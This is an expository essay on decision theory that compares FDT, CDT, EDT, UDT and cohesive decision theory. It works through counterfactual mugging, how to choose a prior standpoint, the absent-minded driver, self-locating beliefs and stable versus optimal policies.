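*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by appealing to the subjunctive dependence between agent and predictor. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes perform the same calculation. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it performs the same calculation as ours depends on what the sign means there. But an agent could still take Left by following the evidential version of cohesive decision theory, which needs no such fact. MacAskill's objection therefore doesn't settle whether the best policy binds an agent that never adopted it.

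Schwarz makes the same complaint using a case with more ordinary stakes. A person can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never face blackmail again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to receive threats. Schwarz thinks the person would be insane not to pay, since she can no longer avoid the threat. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

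He also describes a man who knows that having children will make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children, and he ends up with a much worse life than a follower of CDT who already exists and remains childless. A defender can reply that if FDT didn't recommend having children, the man might never have been born, which by his own values would have been worse. But his choice can't now affect whether he was born, so this case divides the two sides as the bomb case does.

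Schwarz suggests that changing what an agent wants can also provide many of the benefits of a firm disposition. If a person is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, CDT itself recommends refusing the blackmailer, and someone who foresees this has no reason to threaten her. MacAskill prefers to evaluate acts and characters separately, each by its consequences. On his view, it can be right to become a person who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas even though cooperating is the wrong act. Demski objects that the best procedures should lead to the best policies, and the best policies to the best acts. MacAskill's position avoids the bomb, but if Kavka is right about intentions, a person who accepts it may be unable to win the million for intending to drink the toxin.

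### The drinker who expects to give in

Cohesive decision theory also has an awkward case, which Meacham acknowledges. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes there. Suppose a sober evening at the bar is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 6 and an evening of drinking −20, and that she thinks she has a 70% chance of giving in. Going to the bar is then worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11, so under both CDT and EDT she should stay at home. But under cohesive decision theory she should go, because cohesive expected utility assumes that she follows her whole strategy, and the strategy of going and not drinking is worth 10.

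If she could bind herself not to drink, going to the bar would be the right choice. The rule also requires her to go, but without the binding that would make going safe. A defender might say that the rule leads to a bad result only for people who lack the willpower to follow it to the end. But this reply has the same form as the Binding Principle, and Meacham's objection applies to it too: a woman with more willpower would be in a different situation.

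The rule could instead rank only the strategies that she expects to carry out. She would then stay at home, as a sophisticated agent would. But the rule would also leave out paying for a hitchhiker who expects to keep his money, so the rule would no longer require him to pay.

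## From which earlier standpoint should a policy be judged?

An agent that accepts the general pre-commitment rule still has to decide which of its earlier beliefs to use. In counterfactual mugging, before the toss, it would have bound itself to pay Omega because it thought the coin was fair. At another time, it may have had a different opinion of the coin.

### When two earlier selves disagree

Let p be the probability of heads from some standpoint. If Omega never makes a mistake, the policy of paying is worth

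10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100

and the policy of refusing is worth 0. Paying is therefore better whenever p is above 1/101, which is just under 1%.

| Probability of heads | Value of the policy of paying |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,950 |
| 0.1 | 910 |
| 1/101 | 0 |
| 0.005 | −49.5 |
| 0 | −100 |

Suppose a woman thinks in the morning that the coin is fair. At noon, after the toss, a witness who is right 99.5% of the time tells her that it landed tails. In the evening Omega confirms that it was tails and asks her for $100. If someone had explained the game to her in the morning and offered to bind her to a choice, she would have bound herself to pay. If the offer had come at noon, she would have bound herself to refuse. Nobody made her either offer, so she has no real commitment to keep, and the rule "do what you would have bound yourself to do" implies both that she should pay and that she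 should refuse.

A more detailed morning plan that allows for what the witness says may avoid the conflict, depending on what Omega predicts. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega predicts what she would have done if it had landed tails and the witness had told her so. A plan to pay after a report of tails earns her $10,000 whenever the coin lands heads, so in the morning she still wants to pay after such a report. At noon, after hearing that report, she has all but ruled out heads and no longer wants to pay. Suppose instead that Omega predicts only what she would have done after the report she actually heard. In the morning, a plan to pay after a report of tails is then worth half of −49.5, so both selves favour refusing. If she learns by conditionalization and her values stay the same, the two selves can disagree only when what she does in one situation affects what she gets in situations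 that the later self has ruled out.

She could give priority to the morning, because if she had bound herself then, there would have been nothing left to bind at noon. But the same argument gives priority to the previous evening over the morning, and so on back to her first beliefs. Giving priority to the latest standpoint is no better, because that is the present one, from which heads has a probability of zero. She would then just be doing what is best now.

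### Binding that comes too late

Under CDT, the choice of standpoint matters even if the agent learns nothing new, because a commitment helps only if it comes before the prediction. In a version of Newcomb's problem from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor works from the agent's genes, so the best policy from any time after the agent's birth is to take both boxes. If we instead imagine the agent choosing before birth, with the power to alter its genes, the best policy is to take one box. Cooper and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining ex ante value evidentially, which they note is equivalent to using CDT from a standpoint so early that the policy causes everything that depends on it.

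A CDT agent that adopts the pre-commitment rule partway through its life has a mixed policy. Suppose it adopts the rule on 1 June and faces two Newcomb problems in July, with the usual amounts. One predictor scanned the agent in May and the other in late June, and neither makes mistakes. The agent takes both boxes from the first predictor and gets $1,000, because that predictor foresaw the choice from the May scan. It takes one box from the second and gets $1,000,000. An agent that takes one box each time gets $2,000,000.

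A defender of CDT can point out that on 1 June the first prediction had already been made, so a commitment to one-box in that problem could only have cost the agent $1,000. This explains why a CDT agent would adopt the mixed policy, but it is a weak reason to think one-boxing is rational in one problem and irrational in the other, when they differ only in the date of a scan. If the agent had adopted the rule in April, it would have taken one box in both. The general rule was supposed to apply whether or not the agent ever bound itself, so it is odd that what it recommends depends on when the agent adopted it.

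EDT is less sensitive to dates, but going back to an agent's first beliefs doesn't always help an EDT agent either. Meacham imagines one whose initial credences already include what is in the boxes. It never expects to gain from one-boxing, so it would bind itself to take both boxes and would usually end up poor. He denies that this counts against EDT. If the agent doesn't know how reliable the predictor is, the critic is exploiting its ignorance. If it does know, its initial credences don't match the chances it knows about, so it can be expected to do badly.

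### Which beliefs count as initial?

Cohesive decision theory ranks strategies by initial credences, a term Meacham considers several ways to interpret. The simplest interpretation is the first credences the agent ever had. An agent has only one set of these, but Meacham finds the choice arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason to use an agent's first credences rather than, say, its last. A human being's first credences would also be those of an infant, who may not have any.

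He prefers "ur-priors", the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. These don't depend on accidents of the agent's history. Objective Bayesians think everyone ought to start from the same credences, while subjective Bayesians allow different starting points. If the subjective Bayesians are right, an agent needs a way to tell which of the permissible starting points is its own. Its history may not settle this, because it may never have been without evidence.

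A third possibility, which Meacham credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. This gives a unique standpoint only if there is just one way to be ideal. Meacham adds that the initial utilities could also be the ideal subject's. The agent might then have to promote things it has never wanted, and it is hard to describe that as doing what it would have bound itself to do.

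Meacham's second formula averages over the initial credences an agent might have had. Suppose the woman can't remember whether she started out giving heads a probability of 0.5 or 0.005, and thinks the two equally likely. Paying is then worth half of 4,950 plus half of −49.5, or about 2,450. Even if she were only 2% confident that she had started at 0.5, paying would be worth about 50, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss.

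The formula helps an agent that is unsure what it once believed, but the woman remembers what she believed in the morning and at noon, so it doesn't help her choose between those standpoints. To average over them, she would need weights for how much each matters, and her credences don't provide any.

### How much mathematics should a standpoint include?

Omega could use a digit of pi instead of a coin. Suppose it asks for $100 because the trillionth binary digit of pi is 1, and says it would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been 0 and the agent was disposed to pay when the digit is 1. Before anyone works out the digit, 0 and 1 seem equally likely, so the policy of paying seems to be worth $4,950. But the digit could not have been different, and standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, even for an agent without any evidence. If the digit is 1, an agent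 that meets this standard gives 0 a probability of zero from every standpoint and always refuses. Paying can be the better policy only from a standpoint that leaves out some mathematics.

It is hard to say how much knowledge the earlier standpoint should leave out. Anyone who knows that pi is less than 3.5 can work out that its first binary digit after the point is 0. To pay when Omega uses that digit, an agent would have to judge policies from a standpoint that leaves open whether pi is less than 3.5. The agent could hardly rely on that standpoint for the other arithmetic it needs to compare policies.

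Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski 2017) describes a procedure in which a function f sets how much calculation goes into ranking policies. The procedure uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. An agent that can run it for n stages ranks the policies using the inductor's state after f(n) stages, where f(n) is much smaller than n. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's state after n stages and returns an act. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, an agent that can run the inductor for a million stages chooses its policy after about 20. As in UDT1.1, what the agent works out later doesn't change the ranking.

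With enough stages, this agent learns to pay Omega as long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). If f grows more slowly, the agent also pays when the digit is easier to compute, but it chooses its policy with cruder beliefs and takes longer to reach sensible ones. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" and has no principle for choosing f.

The choice of f also has to suit the predictor. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem can calculate for much less time than the agent, so the agent can work out what she predicted. If f(n) is small enough, the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to foresee it, so a policy of one-boxing earns the million. An agent that waits until it has worked out the prediction has no reason to leave the $1,000. Like the CDT agent that binds itself too late, it chooses its policy too late, in this case because it has already calculated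 the prediction.

In another of Demski's cases, a creator runs an agent only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. Planting them is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. To favour planting, the agent has to judge its policies from a standpoint at which it doesn't yet know that it exists. If it can infer its existence from its axioms or from what it senses, there may be no such standpoint.

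In the discussion under Demski's post, Richard Ngo asks whether an even earlier state of the inductor could decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replies that extra levels give more protection against learning too much before choosing, but leave the first choice to even cruder beliefs. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent can know exactly which information to act on only if it has already thought about that information at length, and so learned from it, or was lucky in its starting beliefs. If he is right, an agent that optimises from its starting beliefs can't be sure of escaping their errors.

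One reply is that an agent can learn despite a poor start because its policy can respond to evidence, but this may fail because its starting beliefs also determine which responses look worthwhile. A mistake about that can persist whatever the evidence. A better reply is that an agent needs only a method that works for its own starting beliefs, not for every possible set. Soto allows that some choices of f may do well in our world, and he agrees with Demski that people should study the human prior instead of looking for a general proof.

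### When the starting beliefs are bad

Demski's later essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) shows how such a mistake could persist. Suppose an agent initially thinks it is equally likely to live on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. The agent then learns that it is on Earth, and Omega asks it for $100. If it still judges policies by its initial beliefs, it should refuse whenever the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950. Even if it had initially given Lizard World a probability of only one in a thousand, a reward of $5 million would be enough.

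An agent needs broad starting beliefs to learn what kind of world it lives in, and broad beliefs give some probability to many worlds as silly as Lizard World. UDT therefore recommends paying Omega only if nothing else in the agent's prior outweighs the benefit. Descriptions of the problem usually assume this by giving the agent a prior that contains little besides a fair coin.

Demski also describes a mugging that Omega repeats every week, always based on the same coin toss. After 100 weeks the agent has paid $10,000. If we ignore discounting, the policy of paying for those 100 weeks was worth $495,000 before the toss, so from that standpoint the hundredth payment is as good an idea as the first. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once would feel foolish by then, particularly if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

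One way to avoid paying forever is to let the standpoint move forward in time, which Demski calls Eventual Learning. At each moment the agent judges policies by the beliefs it held at some earlier moment, and that earlier moment advances without limit. For example, an agent might always use its beliefs from ten years ago. It would pay Omega every week for ten years and then stop, because those beliefs would now include the result of the toss. If Omega used a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying. But the condition doesn't set the length of the delay, so ten minutes would satisfy it as well as ten years, and so would always using present beliefs. Demski does not claim that Eventual Learning is a true requirement of rationality.

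In the essay's dialogue, an imagined critic objects that an agent with a moving standpoint will depart from the policy it now considers best, and so has a reason to change itself into an agent whose standpoint never moves. The critic adds that UDT gives up what is best in the actual situation only for a good reason. Demski answers that these are reasons only according to the prior, and good ones only if the prior is good.

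The critic replies that an agent has no choice but to trust its own beliefs. Demski points out that Alice can think Bob's beliefs, or her own future beliefs, are more accurate than her present ones without knowing them in detail. The critic says that Alice can treat those beliefs as evidence once she learns them. To plan for this in advance, though, she would have to consider every set of beliefs she might learn, and there may be too many for her present beliefs to represent. This is a good reason for an agent with limited computing power to revise its prior, but it is less clear that an agent without such limits would have any reason to.

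Demski also sketches another approach, in which the weights in the prior come from an imaginary bargain between the possible states of the world. The two outcomes of a fair coin might then get unequal weights, and the side that pays might agree to a few payments but not to an endless series. But in a single counterfactual mugging, the side that pays gets nothing in return, so it would agree only as part of a larger bargain, which Demski hasn't worked out.

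### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

In Lizard World, the agent's starting beliefs contain too much, but an agent's starting beliefs may also leave possibilities out. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that have never thought of some possibility, rather than merely being unsure about it.

Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and he goes straight, and −10 if they crash. He moves first, but he can predict her policy perfectly. Her best policy is to go straight whatever he does, because he will foresee this and swerve.

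Until Alice sees the other driver go straight, she hasn't considered that he might be crazy and do so whatever her policy is. If she is closed-minded, she ignores the discovery and keeps to her policy. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability q she should have given to a crazy driver at the start, and follows the policy that is best by those revised beliefs. Going straight is worth −10q and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if q is above 1/10. For example, if she thinks q should have been 1/2, going straight is worth −5, so she should swerve.

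She adds a possibility to her starting beliefs and then ranks whole policies again, as an updateless agent would. This differs from ordinary learning because she doesn't treat the fact that he went straight as evidence that he is crazy. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the approach as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

A sane driver can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If he foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy drivers, he can go straight on purpose to make her think of them. She then gets −1 against a driver who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues prevent this with a second version of their rule, in which the agent keeps its old policy whenever revising it would make it exploitable. But under this version Alice also goes straight when the other driver is crazy. They show that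 no version can always be both unexploitable and optimal by the agent's revised beliefs, and they prefer the optimal one. This is sensible with Alice's numbers, because avoiding exploitation lowers her expected utility from −1 to −5.

The approach needs an account of what an agent should have believed about something it had never thought of. Under a popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, the agent should keep the ratios between the probabilities of its old possibilities. This doesn't help Alice, because she needs the probability of the new one. Critics also argue that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Macé and colleagues take the method for setting priors as an input and leave open which method is right.

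Open-minded updatelessness also departs from the original pre-commitment rule. At the start, Alice would have committed to going straight. Under the open-minded rule she swerves, because she follows the commitment she should have made given what she understands now. She is therefore judging her policy from a standpoint she never occupied, and she may have to revise that standpoint again the next time she thinks of something new.

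In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the people who developed the approach says that agents might also revise their priors by reflecting on how priors ought to be set, which could lead them to an objective prior if one exists. Demski illustrates why such reflection matters with a case in which people know exactly what humans value and want to build an AI system that pursues it by UDT. They have narrowed the human prior down to two candidates but can't tell which is right, and one is so bad that giving it even half the weight would lead to catastrophe. They would want the system to find out which candidate is right before relying on either. Demski thinks people are in a similar position with their own priors.

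Someone in that position can still decide what to do when all the candidate priors lead to the same choice. If every prior she takes seriously gives heads a probability above 1/101, and none contains anything like the lizards, she should pay Omega the first time it asks.

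## Can an agent reach the best policy by deciding one step at a time?

Once an agent has settled on a standpoint, it still has to find the policy that is best from there. The number of policies grows so quickly with the number of situations that choosing each act when the time comes would be easier. The woman with the umbrella can do this because she knows which forecast she has heard, and the forecast doesn't depend on what she does. It is harder for an agent that can't tell two of its situations apart, or whose policy affects what someone predicts.

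### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (worth 0 to him), and the second leads home (worth 4). If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another, nor can he keep a tally.

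He can't plan to leave at the second exit, because he has to follow the same instruction at both. Always exiting is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1. He does better if he randomises at each intersection. If he drives on with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the policy is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a fair coin at each intersection is worth 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

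The same problem can arise without forgetfulness, for example when an organisation has to give one simple instruction to many employees who share its aims but act at different times.

The driver can work all this out in the bar, but he runs into difficulty on the road. Suppose he considers only definite plans and decides to drive on at both intersections. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth 2 and driving on only 1, so he wants to change his plan, even though he always knew he would reach an intersection and his preferences haven't changed. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox and show that it can persist even when he is allowed to randomise.

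### Where does the driver think he is?

What the driver should do at an intersection depends partly on his self-locating beliefs, which are his credences about where he is. Suppose he makes the trip many times and drives on with probability 2/3. For every three times he reaches the first intersection, he reaches the second about twice. About three fifths of his arrivals are at the first, so when he arrives at an intersection, his credence that he is at the first is 3/5.

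This method is called generalised thirding. An agent's credence in being at a point s is

P(s) = expected number of times it is at s ÷ expected number of times it is at any point it might now be at

The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget any earlier waking. One third of her expected wakings follow heads, so a thirder assigns heads a credence of 1/3 on waking. A halfer keeps the credence at 1/2, because the woman was sure to wake either way.

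A causal reasoner at an intersection treats whatever he does at the other one as fixed. If he expects to drive on there with probability 2/3, his options are worth the following:

| Act now | If this is the first exit (3/5) | If this is the second exit (2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Drive on | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the policy he chose in the bar.

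He gets a different answer if he keeps the credence of 3/5 but assumes that any probability he picks now will also apply at the other intersection. He then wants to drive on with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. The only policy he would not want to change under this kind of reasoning is to drive on with probability 4/9, which had an expected payoff of only about 1.19 in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning somewhat appealing and think neither is always valid, but they think the driver ought to commit to the policy that was best in the bar.

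A driver who treats his present choice as evidence about the other one can reach the best policy only if he is a halfer. Every trip includes at least one intersection, so reaching one doesn't change a halfer's credences about how the whole trip will go. He therefore repeats the calculation he made in the bar. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs CDT with generalised thirding and EDT with a version of halfing.

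A causal halfer would abandon the best policy, because he would give being at the first exit a credence of 2/3, which makes exiting worth 4/3 and driving on worth 5/3. He can also lose money in an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, where an agent travels a randomly chosen road with either one stop or two and can't tell the stops apart. At each stop, a dealer offers a bet that wins $1.10 on the one-stop road and loses $1 on the two-stop road. A causal halfer accepts every time and loses 45 cents on average, because he loses twice on the longer road. A thirder refuses, and so does an evidential halfer, who foresees that if he accepts at one stop he will accept at both. The loss is therefore an argument against combining halfing with causal reasoning, not against halfing alone.

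Other theorists deny that there is a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider when planning and when acting, but they find no inconsistency between the two. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that the problem disappears if we describe decisions so that nobody meets the same situation twice on one path. For instance, we could replace the driver with two people who each decide at most once, and toss a coin to determine who goes first. Each person has a probability of 1/2 of deciding at the first exit and 1/3 of deciding at the second, since the other person must have gone first and driven on. By ordinary conditionalization, someone who has to decide should have a credence of 3/5 that they are at the first exit, as a thirder does.

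### Why the best policy passes a local check

A policy is stable, or "ratifiable", if an agent that expects to follow it everywhere else has no reason to depart from it now. To see which policies are stable for the driver, suppose he expects to drive on with probability p. At the first exit, driving on instead of exiting gains him 4 − 3p. At the second, it loses him 3. He is sure to reach the first and has a probability p of reaching the second, so by generalised thirding the expected gain from driving on is

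[(4 − 3p) − 3p] ÷ (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) ÷ (1 + p)

The numerator is the rate at which the policy's value in the bar changes as p increases. The denominator is the number of intersections he expects to reach. So on the road, he prefers to drive on exactly when a slightly higher p would have increased the policy's value in the bar. He is indifferent only at p = 2/3, so this is his only stable policy.

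Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that every ex ante optimal policy is stable for a causal thirder. If an agent changes its policy slightly, the change in ex ante value is approximately the sum of the changes at each point where the policy applies, weighted by how often the agent expects to be there. Generalised thirding uses the same weights. So if the agent could gain by departing from its policy now, it could have gained by changing the policy slightly at the start, and the policy would not have been optimal.

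*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends this approach to games with several players and proves that every finite game has such an equilibrium. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass), the players instead choose their strategies before the game starts and stay committed to them.

### Stable policies that are not the best

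The converse is false. Suppose an agent will choose between A and B twice, and can't tell the two occasions apart. It gets 10 if it chooses A both times, 4 if it chooses B both times, and 0 otherwise. If it chooses A with probability q each time, its policy is worth 10q² + 4(1 − q)².

| Policy it expects to follow | Value of choosing A now | Value of choosing B now | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
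| Always A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A with probability 2/7 | 20/7 | 20/7 | 20/7 |

All three policies are stable, but only the first is optimal. The third is the worst policy available. It is also fragile, because an agent even slightly more likely to choose A would strictly prefer A. Always choosing B is more robust, since an agent that expected to choose A a quarter of the time would still prefer B, by 3 to 2.5.

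The agent would have to change both choices to gain anything, but a causal reasoner considers changing only one. Better self-locating beliefs wouldn't help, because the agent always makes both choices and their payoffs are symmetrical.

An evidential reasoner avoids always choosing B if choosing A now is evidence that it also chooses A on the other occasion. But suppose it makes one choice in the morning and the other in the evening, can tell them apart, and by evening has forgotten its morning choice. It can then have a different instruction for each, so choosing A in the morning need not be evidence that it will choose A in the evening. If it takes its evening instruction as given, choosing B both times is stable again. If it could remember its morning choice, it could work backwards, see that it would choose A in the evening after choosing A in the morning, and so start with A.

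### Deciding from inside a prediction

A predictor who simulates an agent creates a similar problem, because the agent can't tell whether it is the real chooser or the simulation. Cooper and colleagues ask whether this uncertainty could always lead a causal reasoner to approve of the best policy. It can in Newcomb's problem if the simulation cares about the real agent's money, because one-boxing is then better whenever the agent's credence in being the simulation is above 1/1001.

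The case of the less accurate predictor, who is right 75% of the time, shows why the agent should be a thirder. Cooper and colleagues suppose that the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she fills the opaque box at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. There is always one real agent, and half the time there is also a simulation, so a thirder assigns a credence of 1/3 to being the simulation, while a halfer assigns 1/4.

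The thirder and the halfer both take one box when the opaque box could hold a million dollars. If it could hold only $2,500, then before the prediction a policy of one-boxing is worth $1,875 and a policy of two-boxing $1,625. The thirder calculates that one-boxing gains $2,500 with probability 1/3 and loses $1,000 with probability 2/3, an average gain of about $167, and so follows the better policy. The halfer calculates that one-boxing loses $125 on average, and so takes both boxes.

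The same reasoning can apply to transparent boxes if the predictor simulates an agent that sees a full box. An agent that sees the million may then be the simulated one, and if it is, taking only that box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. When a policy has separate instructions for different observations, Cooper and colleagues check each instruction while holding the others fixed.

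### When nobody runs an exact copy

Many predictors and twins don't copy an agent exactly. To cover them, Cooper and colleagues allow any part of the environment to respond to the agent's policy through its own dependence function. In their main example, identical twins Dorothea and Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must choose whether to cooperate with the other or testify against her. After taking a drug that stops her forming memories, Theodora makes her choice twice. If she testifies either time, it counts against Dorothea.

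Cooperating costs Dorothea 2 whatever Theodora does, but she gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave exactly like this if, at each awakening, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then with probability 5/6 copied what the majority did and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations of her and one real Dorothea, and assign probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

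Her policy is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which gives these results:

| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Ex ante value | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy, 0.88, is stable because the expected gain from influencing Theodora as a simulation equals the expected cost of cooperating as the real Dorothea, at about 0.29. Never cooperating is also stable, because if Dorothea expects the other simulations to testify, a single simulation that cooperates will lose the vote. She also has no reason to depart from the worst policy, which is about 0.36.

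Some dependence functions have no exact simulation model. Suppose Theodora cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), so that she always cooperates if Dorothea tosses a fair coin and never does if Dorothea always testifies. With N simulations of a fair coin-tosser, there is a small chance that all N testify. Theodora would then have to testify, even though she is supposed to be certain to cooperate with a fair coin-tosser, because the simulations would look exactly like those of someone who always testifies.

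Cooper and colleagues therefore develop four approaches, each with its own condition:

| Approach | What the dependence function must be | What they prove |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of simulations | A polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients | Every optimal policy is stable |
| Approximations with more and more simulations | Continuous, meaning without jumps | Some stable policies of the approximate problems approach optimal ones |
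| Simulations that match the effects of small changes in the agent's policy | Differentiable, meaning that it has a definite rate of change everywhere | Every optimal policy is stable |
| "Generalised generalised thirding", without simulations | Differentiable | Every optimal policy is stable |

The result for approximations is weaker than it looks, because an approximation can stay close to the true function and still have many small wiggles, each of which can create another stable policy. With badly chosen approximations, almost any policy can be the limit of stable ones.

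Generalised generalised thirding weights each part of the environment by how strongly it responds to small changes in the agent's policy. The agent's credence in being that part is proportional to this weight times the number of times the part is expected to act. In another version of the twins' problem, the chance that Theodora cooperates both times is 0.8p + 0.1, and a drug makes Dorothea cooperate with the same probability. No finite number of simulations can reproduce this exactly, because Theodora's chance of cooperating at each awakening is a square root. Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and Theodora a weight of 2 at each awakening, so Dorothea has a credence of 1/6 in being herself and 5/6 in being Theodora. Cooperating is then better by 1/6 whatever policy she expects to follow, so the only stable policy is to always cooperate, which is also the best policy.

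These numbers are harder to accept as credences about who Dorothea is, because they depend on how strongly Theodora responds to her, and other weights would have worked as well. The method also requires an agent to take seriously that it might be someone it can see it is not. If the twins wore different-coloured shoes, Dorothea could look down and rule out being Theodora. A causal reasoner would then testify, even though cooperating might still be the better policy. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by allowing an agent to believe it might be someone whose observations differ from its own. One justification is that if something is sure to act as the agent does, the agent should treat it like an exact copy. Someone who finds this implausible can accept the theorems and still deny that they give a causal reasoner a good reason to one-box.

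### Where the method breaks down

The theorems don't cover dependence functions that jump. In a counterexample from Cooper and colleagues, an agent has a bottle of wine, and a predictor poisoned it the day before if she foresaw any chance that the agent would drink it. Drinking clean wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle 0 and drinking poison −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

But an agent that expects to follow this policy is sure the wine is clean. If it is the real agent, it gains 1 by drinking. If it is inside the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because it expects the real agent to leave the bottle alone. It therefore prefers to drink, so the best policy isn't stable.

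This result holds for any theory of self-locating beliefs that meets two modest conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being an exact copy of itself that has a chance of existing, and think that its act makes that copy more likely to act the same way. Second, it must give no credence to situations that its policy makes impossible. An agent could avoid drinking by breaking the second condition and giving a credence above 1/101 to the wine being poisoned, but it would then fear something it knew could not happen.

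The theorems also require the agent and its simulations to randomise independently. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If the real agent and the simulation toss separate coins, choosing a box at random gains the agent 50 cents on average. If their coins always match, any box the agent takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither box thinks the $3 is equally likely to be in either, so it prefers to pay for one.

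### Searching among stable policies

Where the theorems apply, a local check can rule out a policy, because an unstable policy is never optimal. If only one policy is stable, as in the absent-minded driver problem, the check also identifies the best policy. Otherwise the agent has to compare the stable policies by their ex ante values.

An agent can't make that comparison by adding up local gains. If the driver plans in the bar to always drive on, his plan is worth 1. Lowering p, his probability of driving on, would initially raise that value at a rate of 2 per unit. If that rate held all the way to p = 0, always exiting would be worth 3, but it is worth 0. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) warns about this kind of error, although it reports that a stable policy always exists in games with imperfect recall.

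Finding the best policy can be hard even for a computer. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) reports that it is NP-complete to tell whether some policy reaches a target value or every policy falls short by a given margin, so no known method solves all such problems efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Looking for a stable policy by making small improvements is easier, but the result depends on where the search starts. In the problem with two choices, an agent moves towards always choosing A if it starts with q above 2/7, and towards always choosing B if it starts below. It could start from many values of q and keep the best result, but it would then be comparing whole policies again.

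## What should an agent do when several policies are equally good?

When an agent compares whole policies by their ex ante value, two or more may tie for best. Meacham's version of the pre-commitment rule requires only that an act belong to "a" strategy with the highest cohesive expected utility, so it permits any act that some best strategy assigns to the present situation. The agent doesn't have to use the same best strategy next time, so its acts taken together may not follow any single best strategy.

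Often this does no harm. If carrying the umbrella is worth 8, always carrying it and following the forecast are both worth 8. The woman can switch between these policies as often as she likes and still expect 8, because her act after a dry forecast has no effect on what she gets after a forecast of rain. The same holds whenever the value of a policy is a sum of separate contributions, one from each situation:

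EU(π) = v₁(π(1)) + v₂(π(2)) + … + vₙ(π(n))

Here π(1) is the act that the policy assigns to situation 1, and v₁ is what that act contributes. A policy is best exactly when it maximises every term, so any mixture of best policies is also best. A mixture can fail to be best only if what one act contributes depends on another act.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz distinguishes choosable plans from implementable ones. A plan is choosable if it would be a rational choice among all the plans for the same series of acts. It is implementable if, at each point, the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes. Dynamic consistency requires the choosable plans and the implementable plans to be the same. For the hitchhiker under CDT, the best plan is choosable but not implementable, because he can't rationally pay once he is in town. Ties can cause the opposite failure, in which the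 rule permits each act in a series but no rational agent would choose the whole series.

### Two copies and two letters

The counterexample that led Wei Dai to revise updateless decision theory (UDT) involves a tie between equally good policies. Someone copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets 10 if they choose different letters and nothing otherwise.

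| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | 0 |
| AB | A | B | 10 |
| BA | B | A | 10 |
| BB | B | B | 0 |

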